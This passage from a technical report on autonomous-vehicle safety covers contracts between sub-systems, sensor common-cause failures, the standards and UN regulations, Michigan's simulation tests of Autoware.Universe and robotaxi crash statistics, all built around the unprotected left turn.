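STPA also requires companies to share more technical information than is usual in the car industry. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) reports interviews with 14 safety experts who had an average of 15 years in the industry. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency with each other. Eleven thought a supplier's analysis should include only its own sub-system. The paper therefore proposes a version of STPA in which each supplier analyses its own part and treats the rest of the car as black boxes. This works only if the supplier has a precise description of each box's inputs and outputs.

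### Contracts between sub-systems

A contract gives such a description by stating what a sub-system guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. The next table has three contracts for the running example: one for sensing, one for planning, and one for the controller and drive. The planner depends on the other two. All three contracts cover oncoming cars at 25–40 mph.

| Sub-system | Assumptions | Guarantees |
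|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Nothing hides the first 110 m of the oncoming lane | Every oncoming car within 110 m is on the object list. Its listed distance is at most 1 m too long, and its true speed is at most 5% above the listed speed. The list arrives within 0.3 s of the sensor reading |
| Planning | The sensing guarantees hold, and oncoming drivers accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | The car starts the turn only if every listed car is at least 6.1 s away. The command follows within 0.1 s of the list |
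| Controller and drive | The road is dry and the actuators are healthy | The car starts to move within 0.1 s of the command and travels 17 m in another 4.1 s |

Together, these should guarantee that the turning car leaves the conflict zone before an oncoming car arrives. The worst case is at the low end of the speed range. A car listed at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) with a gap of 6.1 s appears to be 68.3 m away. With the largest permitted errors, it is 67.3 m away and travelling at 11.8 m/s. If its driver accelerates at 1 m/s², it arrives after 4.76 s. The turning car is clear after 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 4.1 = 4.6 s, with just over 0.1 s to spare. At 40 mph, the margin is almost half a second.

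Cars that are not on the list must also be harmless. A car 110 m away travelling at 40 mph would take 5.3 s to arrive, even if it accelerated at 1 m/s², so it is not a threat.

The whole turn is guaranteed to be safe only under assumptions that no sub-system can guarantee: an open view, oncoming drivers who stay within the limits, a dry road and working actuators. Writing the contracts also reveals a fault in the planner's rule. A car approaching at 10 mph with a gap of 6.1 s is only 27 m away. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it arrives after 4.2 s, while the turning car is still in the zone. The planner therefore needs a longer gap threshold for slow cars. Testers might not have tried this case because a slow car seems safer.

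A sub-system can fail to provide its guarantee without breaking its contract if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose an opposing car turning left blocks the view of the oncoming lane beyond 52 m, and a hidden car is approaching at 40 mph from 60 m away. Sensing's contract covers only an open view, so it allows sensing to deliver an empty list of cars. The planner's contract then allows it to start the turn. The hidden car arrives 3.4 s later and hits the turning car.

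To fix this, the sensing system can report whether its assumption holds, for example by sending the planner the length of lane it can see. The planner may then start the turn only if that length is at least 110 m. Some assumptions can't be checked this way. No sensor can detect beforehand that an oncoming driver travelling at 25 mph will accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² and arrive after 4.2 s. To handle that case, the car would need a larger margin or a plan that lets it stop before the commit point.

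Learned perception makes contracts harder to guarantee, because nobody wrote down the rule by which a neural network recognises a car. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to understand such components well enough to rule out faults, and they call proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" speculative. Developers can still measure how often a network meets its contract. If it makes no errors in 3,000 independent test turns, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need 3 million turns without an error. Either result applies only to conditions like those tested.

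A contract can also fail on timing alone. The Autoware vehicle that He and Shi measured would miss the 0.3 s limit in a typical frame. Detection takes longer when there are more objects, so a timing guarantee needs an assumption about how busy the intersection is.

The uncertainty carries over to the whole turn. If sensing breaks its contract in one turn in 1,000, and planning and control each break theirs in one in 100,000, the combined guarantee fails in at most 1.02 turns in 1,000, and improving the planner's proof would hardly lower that bound.

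### When two sensors miss the same car

Adding a second sensor can improve detection. Suppose that lidar and radar each miss an oncoming car in one turn in 1,000, and that the planner waits if either detects it. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the car in one turn in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

But some misses have a common cause, such as a power cut or a dirty patch that covers both sensors. Let *p* be the share of turns in which each sensor misses the car and β the share of those misses that have a common cause. Both sensors then miss it with a probability of

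β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If β is 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.00095², or about 51 in a million. A fleet that makes 20,000 such turns a day would have a double miss about once a day, instead of once every 50 days.

| Case | Turns per million in which all sensors miss the car |
|---|---|
| Two independent sensors | 1 |
| Two sensors, 1% of misses have a common cause | 11 |
| Two sensors, 5% of misses have a common cause | 51 |
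| Three sensors, 5% of misses have a common cause that affects all three | 50 |
| Two sensors, each ten times better, 5% of misses have a common cause | 5 |

Adding a third sensor hardly helps if it shares the weakness of the other two. Reducing the common causes of failure from 5% to 1% helps far more.

Sensors can fail together even without a shared fault. Suppose that it rains heavily in 1% of turns, that each sensor misses one car in ten in heavy rain, and that neither misses any in other weather. Each sensor still misses one car in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses in the rain are independent, both sensors miss the car in one rainy turn in 100, or 100 of every million turns overall. The operator could eliminate these double misses by not allowing the turn in heavy rain.

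Developers can check whether the two sensors' misses are independent by recording both sensors on the same drives. In 100,000 turns, each sensor should miss about 100 times. If the misses are independent, a double miss is unlikely, since the expected number is 0.1. If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause common to both, about five double misses should occur. Developers couldn't distinguish these cases by testing each sensor separately, because each would miss about 100 times in both.

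### What the standards cover

Several standards divide up this work, and each covers a different part.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software | Hazards that arise when everything works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a function or gaps in its specification, and from foreseeable misuse | Faults, which ISO 26262 covers |
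| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in vehicles, including their training data, testing and monitoring | The safety of the complete car, and any universal limit on errors |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a complete ADS | Driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise |
| UL 4600 | The topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address | Pass marks, and a prescribed way of designing or testing the product |

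ISO 26262 covers a steering motor that breaks in mid-turn. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers a camera that misses an oncoming car in low sun, as well as a rule that makes the car brake after the commit point. If the camera's network missed the oncoming car because its training data contained too few examples of low sun, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies.

Many hazards fall under more than one standard. A worn lens, for example, is a fault that gradually limits what the camera can detect, and Zhong and colleagues assign it to both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They consider the combined use of the two standards still exploratory. According to Nouri and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends STPA. But STPA and ISO 26262 use different terms (a "system" in STPA is an "item" in ISO 26262), and published guides disagree about where STPA results belong in a carmaker's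 process.

None of the five standards sets an acceptable number of crashes per million left turns, so a developer has to choose a target and justify it.

### The safety case

The developer does this in a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about the whole car into smaller claims, each backed by evidence. In the running example, the main claim might be that the ADS makes unprotected left turns at the permitted intersections without unreasonable risk. The table lists some of the smaller claims that support it.

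| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the important hazards | STPA, FMEA, fault trees, past incidents | The control structure leaves out a source of commands |
| Sensing meets its contract | Recorded turns, with positions measured independently | The test data have the same gaps as the training data |
| The planner meets its contract | A proof or simulations | The software on the road differs from the version tested |
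| The contracts together make the turn safe | The timing calculation | Oncoming cars outside the 25–40 mph range |
| The sensors rarely miss the same car | Joint recordings of both sensors | Weather that the recordings do not include |
| The assumptions still hold on the road | Monitoring of the fleet | New driving habits or a changed road layout |

The last column is as important as the evidence. Developers want their own safety case to succeed, so they may collect support for each claim without looking hard for reasons to doubt it. An independent reviewer can start from the last column.

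Test drives alone cannot show that the combined system is safe if the allowed failure rate is very low. For the most critical computer systems, Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion demands. If each left turn counts as a demand, a developer would need about 3 billion turns without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. The developer must therefore also argue from knowledge of how the system works and how its backups limit the damage. That knowledge is limited for learned parts, so the safety argument depends more on the checks around them.

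A safety case also needs updating after the car enters service. The European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators for this, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of vehicle-regulation documents. Some indicators count crashes and injuries, while others measure warning signs such as near misses. In a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of human drivers, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator is an obvious fit for the left turn, where the danger comes from a car crossing the path. The time between the turning car leaving the conflict zone and the next car arriving would be more informative.

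### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. It held two votes because the countries belong to two different agreements. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, gives the results.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
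| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
| Approval in one country is valid in the others | Yes | No |

As of late 2026, the rules have been adopted but do not yet bind manufacturers. The secretary of the working party behind them expected them to enter into force in January 2027. They require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, produce evidence in the form of a safety case that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance continuously and record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, adds that testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and that authorities may ask for further tests.

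The draft set no numerical performance limits, such as a minimum gap for a left turn or a maximum rate of missed vehicles. It required that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the ADS must also perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The forum's draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not presume that any one approach is better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different minimum gaps for the same turn and both comply.

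This flexibility makes sense for a manoeuvre in which a safe gap depends on the car's acceleration, its sensors and the view. A fixed limit of 6.1 s would be too strict for some cars and too lenient for others. But the flexibility puts a heavy burden on the authority, which has to judge whether an argument is sound instead of checking a test result.

National rules still differ. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. China is drafting mandatory standards based on the global regulation but with more detailed technical requirements, according to a ministry statement in 24 Chasa's *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*.

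In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation specifically covers the safety of an ADS. The US vote does not change this, because each country decides for itself whether to adopt rules made under the 1998 agreement. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt them. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the possible topics include safety cases and safety management systems.

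Regulators also face the problem of divided responsibility that contracts are meant to solve. An October 2026 paper from the UK, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving an ADS as a separate unit, so that a supplier could sell it for several car models without repeating the whole assessment. The paper warns that the requirements are difficult to split, that companies may withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear. In the running example, the ADS supplier would have to guarantee a safe gap for a car whose braking and acceleration systems come from another company. The paper suggests that the two companies share safety management duties and validate the ADS in the actual vehicle.

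End-to-end systems have the opposite problem, because they have fewer internal boundaries where engineers can write a contract or look for a cause. At the same October meeting, Japan said that it is difficult to reproduce such a system's decisions and to find the root cause of a crash. It proposed that the working group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.

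## Testing and measuring the whole car

A safety case also needs evidence of how the complete car drives in traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of this kind in October 2026, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Their method treats the car as a black box, so outside testers can use it without knowing how the software works. One part, the competency test, puts the car in set situations, much like a learner's driving test. The other part, the traffic simulation, sends the car round a whole route among simulated human drivers and estimates how often it crashes.

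### Choosing cases by risk

Each competency is one driving task. For the unprotected left turn, two numbers define a test case: the oncoming car's distance and its speed when it enters the intersection. The testers calculate how hard the tested car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, then grade the case by comparing the answer with recorded human driving and the physical limits of a car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, give these limits for the left turn:

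| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Acceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.33 | Up to 0.38 |
| Low | 0.33–2.37 | 0.38–1.96 |
| Medium | 2.37–4.18 | 1.96–2.73 |
| High | 4.18–7.06 | 2.73–2.87 |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 | Above 2.87 |

The testers leave out trivial and infeasible cases and sample the high-risk region most densely. They assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, within a distance that shrinks as the risk grows:

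radius = 1 / risk

If a high-risk case is rated twice as risky as a low-risk one, passing it is evidence for a circle of half the radius. Testers therefore need about four times as many cases to cover the same area. If the car passes them all, the testers certify the competency at a stated confidence level, here 95%.

That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases, which can fail. In the comparison of eight autopilots, several systems passed a hard test and failed an easier one. Similar cases also had different outcomes in the Michigan results. In one task, an oncoming car drifts into the tested car's lane, and four of the cases began with 2.18 to 2.28 s to a collision. The tested car avoided a crash in all three runs of one case and crashed in all nine runs of the other three.

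### The results for Autoware.Universe

The team tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on 14 competencies. The car drove each of 783 cases three times in simulation. A single collision was enough to fail a competency.

Autoware.Universe passed six tests and failed the other eight. In the six it passed, it followed the car ahead and responded correctly to cars cutting in, a car drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at crosswalks, traffic lights, and a stopped car partly blocking the lane.

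| Failed competency | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 109 of 153 |
| Another car turning left across the tested car's path | 165 of 297 |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 102 of 222 |
| Turning right | 36 of 111 |
| Merging into a roundabout | 8 of 120 |
| Another car turning right in front of the tested car | 6 of 216 |
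| Unprotected left turn | 7 of 273 |

These are not crash rates for ordinary driving, because the test leaves out the easy cases that make up most of it.

The car was usually very cautious in the unprotected left turn. The next table shows the time between one car leaving the conflict zone and the other entering it.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Collision | 7 |
| Less than 1 s between the cars | 18 |
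| 1.4 s | 1 |
| 4.2 s to just under 5 s | 26 |
| 5 s or more | 221 |

In the running example, the planner aims for a 1.5 s margin. Only one run came close to that. In the other runs, the car either waited much longer or had almost no margin.

All seven collisions began with the cars 0.4 to 1.1 s from impact. The tested car was already braking at an average of 1.85 to 2.68 m/s², but it needed to brake at 2.1 to 9.4 m/s². At the upper end, braking alone may not have been enough. When other cars cut in, Autoware.Universe braked similarly gently, at about 2 m/s², whether the situation required 0.1 or 4.9 m/s². This suggests that a comfort setting also limits the car's response in an emergency.

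The seven collisions came from five cases, and no case ended in a collision in all three runs. Three runs can therefore miss a fault, because a case that causes a collision one time in three has a 30% chance of producing three runs without one.

The car did far worse when it was going straight and another car turned left in front of it. In 63 of the 165 collisions, the other car began its turn when the tested car had at most 1.3 m left before the conflict zone. In the other 102, the tested car had more time but held its speed of 5 m/s after the turn began. It then braked too late and too gently, or in 23 runs not at all. It had the right of way, but a careful driver would have slowed down.

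### Making rare encounters frequent

The competency test doesn't show how often a car would crash in normal traffic. A realistic simulation could, but almost all of its miles would be uneventful. Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous encounters more frequent and then giving each one less weight in the result.

Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 speeds up just as the self-driving car starts its left turn. The car crashes in a fifth of these encounters and in no others, so the true rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 20 crashes per million turns. A realistic simulation of 10,000 turns would include about one such driver and probably no crash.

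Now let the oncoming driver speed up in half of the simulated turns. Each of these turns gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

In 10,000 turns, about 5,000 drivers speed up and 1,000 crashes follow. The estimated rate is

1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

or 20 per million turns, which is the true rate. The estimate is unbiased because the encounters are 5,000 times as frequent and count for one 5,000th as much. Its random error is about 3%. A realistic simulation would need about 56 million turns to be as precise.

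The method works well only if the testers make the right encounters frequent. In this example, turns with a steady oncoming driver now make up half of all turns instead of nearly all, so each has a weight of about 2. If an unforeseen fault caused a crash in one of them, that crash would add 200 per million to the estimate, ten times the previous total. The estimate would still be right on average over many simulations, but any single simulation could be far off.

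In the Michigan simulation, the software repeats this choice at every time step. For each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make a certain move by the probability that the move would cause a crash. It then makes the most dangerous vehicle more likely to make such moves, while the others drive normally. The weight of a lap is the product of the weights at every step. Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car, so the simulation may put too little emphasis on situations that are easy for people but hard for the tested car.

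The simulated human drivers also have to crash at a realistic rate. Each has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and the team adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled that in official records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated route with intersections, roundabouts and an unprotected left turn. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

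### Why this does not describe robotaxis

Autoware.Universe is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Autoware.Universe's rate is equivalent to 3,010 per million miles. The two studies count crashes differently, but that cannot account for a gap this large.

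The test also covered only part of Autoware. The team skipped its perception software and gave it the true position of every object, so the crashes came from later stages, such as prediction and planning. Real sensors could have added more crashes. The result is older than its publication date, because Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same crash rate in May 2025 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. That version gives the number of passed tasks as six in the abstract but eight in the introduction.

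The team also tested the method on a track. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove on an empty track among virtual cars, and the crashes resembled those in the simulation. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the company's driver-assistance software passed all ten of its cases, but ten are too few to show that a system is reliable. In five of them, a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path.

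### Tracing a crash to its cause

A black-box test can reveal a failure without explaining it. In one simulated lap, Autoware.Universe had a green light for its left turn but slowed down and stopped, blocking the traffic behind it. Researchers traced this to the prediction software, which did not use traffic-light data, although Autoware's planner receives it. The software predicted that a car on the cross street would keep going through a red light, so the planner yielded to a car that was about to stop.

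Engineers can look for such causes by replaying a crash in simulation and replacing one module's output with perfect data. If the crash disappears when the planner receives the true positions and speeds, perception contributed to it. They then restore the original perception output and replace the next module's output.

This can point to several parts at once. In the earlier example of small losses adding up, the turning car was still in the conflict zone when the oncoming car arrived. The table shows the four deviations corrected one at a time.

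| What engineers correct | Turning car is clear after | Oncoming car arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.65 s | 5.57 s | Collision |
| The tracked speed | – | 5.57 s | The planner rejects the gap and waits |
| Processing time, from 0.79 s to 0.5 s | 5.36 s | 5.57 s | Clears by 0.21 s |
| The late response of the drive | 5.55 s | 5.57 s | Clears by 0.02 s |
| Acceleration, from 1.5 to 2 m/s² | 5.01 s | 5.57 s | Clears by 0.56 s |

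The collision results from the combination of errors. Correcting any one of them prevents it, so a team that tried only one correction would blame whichever part it had chosen. Correcting only the drive would also leave a margin so small that the next minor deviation would use it up.

In fault injection, engineers start with a safe drive and add an error, such as a delayed message, a frozen object list or a wrong speed, until the car fails. In the running example, the turning car needs 4.6 s and the planner requires a gap of 6.1 s. The turning car avoids a collision as long as the oncoming car is no more than 33% faster than its tracked speed. An extra delay of 0.5 s lowers that limit to 20%, so engineers who inject one fault at a time would overestimate how much error the car can tolerate.

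Both methods need simulated drivers who react to the car. If a corrected module makes the car start its turn earlier, a real oncoming driver might brake, but a recorded one will do exactly what it did in the original drive.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use software to search for situations in which the car fails. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that analyses a simulated drive without a collision and finds near misses, moments when a small change could have caused one. Foresee restarts the simulation just before such a moment and alters the nearest road user, for instance by changing a car's steering or replacing it with a faster model.

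The evaluation covered 34,416 simulations with modular and end-to-end systems. Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and found them 2.5 times as fast. It exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing tool that predicts failures, and was 1.4 times as fast. Adding Foresee to DriveFuzz, another search tool, exposed up to 94% more failures.

A search like this shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen on the road. Foresee can also pick any steering angle that the simulator accepts, so it may make another vehicle swerve in a way that no driver could avoid. Engineers have to separate these failures from the ones that reveal a real fault in the car.

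### When automated cars meet each other

Most simulated tests have one automated car, surrounded by vehicles that follow a script or a simple formula. As fleets grow, robotaxis will meet each other more often. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, keeping its start and destination, the two cars collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

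Their tool, EVITA, searches for situations like this. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely reason. The search favours tests with many different interactions but few cars, because engineers can understand a crash between two cars more easily than one among five.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also tests several automated cars together. Both tools generated tests for Baidu's Apollo on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, with two four-way intersections.

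| Tool | Collisions | Distinct types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| EVITA | 53 | 14 |
| DoppelTest | 30 | 4 |

The collision types differ in the point, speed and angle of impact. Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their results on highways and suburban roads fit this, but the Apollo results do not. In the Apollo tests, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions but found fewer collisions. The collisions came mainly from failed overtaking, so the study does not show how two automated cars would handle a left turn. For example, two copies of the same planner might both wait, or both predict that the other will yield.

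### One incident in 123,560 left turns

Road data avoid the problem of unrealistic simulations, but serious failures are rare. When Cruise recalled its software after the June 2022 crash, it reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, or about 8 per million.

A single incident leaves a wide range of possible rates. If incidents happen independently, the number in a given set of turns follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ. The 95% interval runs from the λ at which one or more incidents would have a probability of only 2.5% to the λ at which one or fewer would:

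1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

(1 + λ)e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.57

Dividing both by 123,560 gives a range of about 0.2 to 45 per million turns. The upper end is one in 22,000. (The earlier figure of one in 26,000 is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% on one side.)

The data are therefore consistent with both a very rare fault and one that a fleet making 20,000 such turns a day would encounter almost daily. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired software had an incident rate below 8 per million turns, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without another incident. The count also covers only this kind of incident, so it doesn't give the rate of all left-turn crashes.

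### Robotaxi crash statistics

Waymo has far more data, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares Waymo's own analysis with the IIHS study, published in July 2026. The figures come from TechSpot, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
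|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human benchmark | Police data from the same areas, adjusted for location and road type | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas |
| Injury crashes per mile | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

Counting all crashes that a human driver would probably report to the police, IIHS found that Waymo had 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

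Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, a difference of 390, which implies about 16 crashes instead of 406. Intersections would then account for 40% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but less than a tenth of Waymo's. This is encouraging for left turns, but the figure also includes other conflicts, such as those with drivers who run red lights. A fleet could also get a good result by avoiding difficult left turns.

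The human benchmark is partly an estimate, because Waymo applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the correction, the overall reduction would be roughly 75% instead of 82%, so it does not explain the result. Other differences are harder to measure. According to Auto.cz, Waymo acknowledges that its areas get almost no snow and that the comparison leaves out some factors, such as the time of day.

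Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) summarises the independent criticism. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Other critics object to comparing new cars that carry expensive sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. IIHS president David Harkey considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. These objections limit what the statistics prove, but none shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

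Federal crash reports give more detail about individual crashes. Waymo has reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, compared with 219 in all of 2025 and 69 in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The fleet also grew, so the totals do not show that the cars became less safe. Of this year's crashes, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped and 65 while it was driving straight, so at most 39 happened during turns, lane changes or anything else.

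Some crashes in the "stopped" group may still involve a turn. In October 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta was finishing a left turn into a one-way street when it stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way. The truck's trailer then scraped the stationary car, and a passenger went to hospital with minor injuries, according to a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A search for "left turn" can also find crashes in which the turn had not begun. In another Atlanta report in The Machine Record, from September 2026, a car ran into the back of a Waymo waiting in a left-turn lane at a red light.

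To measure the risk of unprotected left turns, companies would have to publish how many their cars make and the phase of the turn in which each crash happened. Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of turns, because a car can drive many miles without turning left across traffic.

### Current investigations

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because Waymo cars had continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the NTSB is also investigating the school-bus violations, and NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January. These federal investigations, which made news in autumn 2026, do not concern turns.

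The school-bus case is relevant to the left turn because it concerns whether a software fix worked, and Cruise also relied on a software fix after the June 2022 crash. Waymo said it had installed its fix in all affected vehicles by November 2025, but most of the incidents under review happened after that. The company says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.
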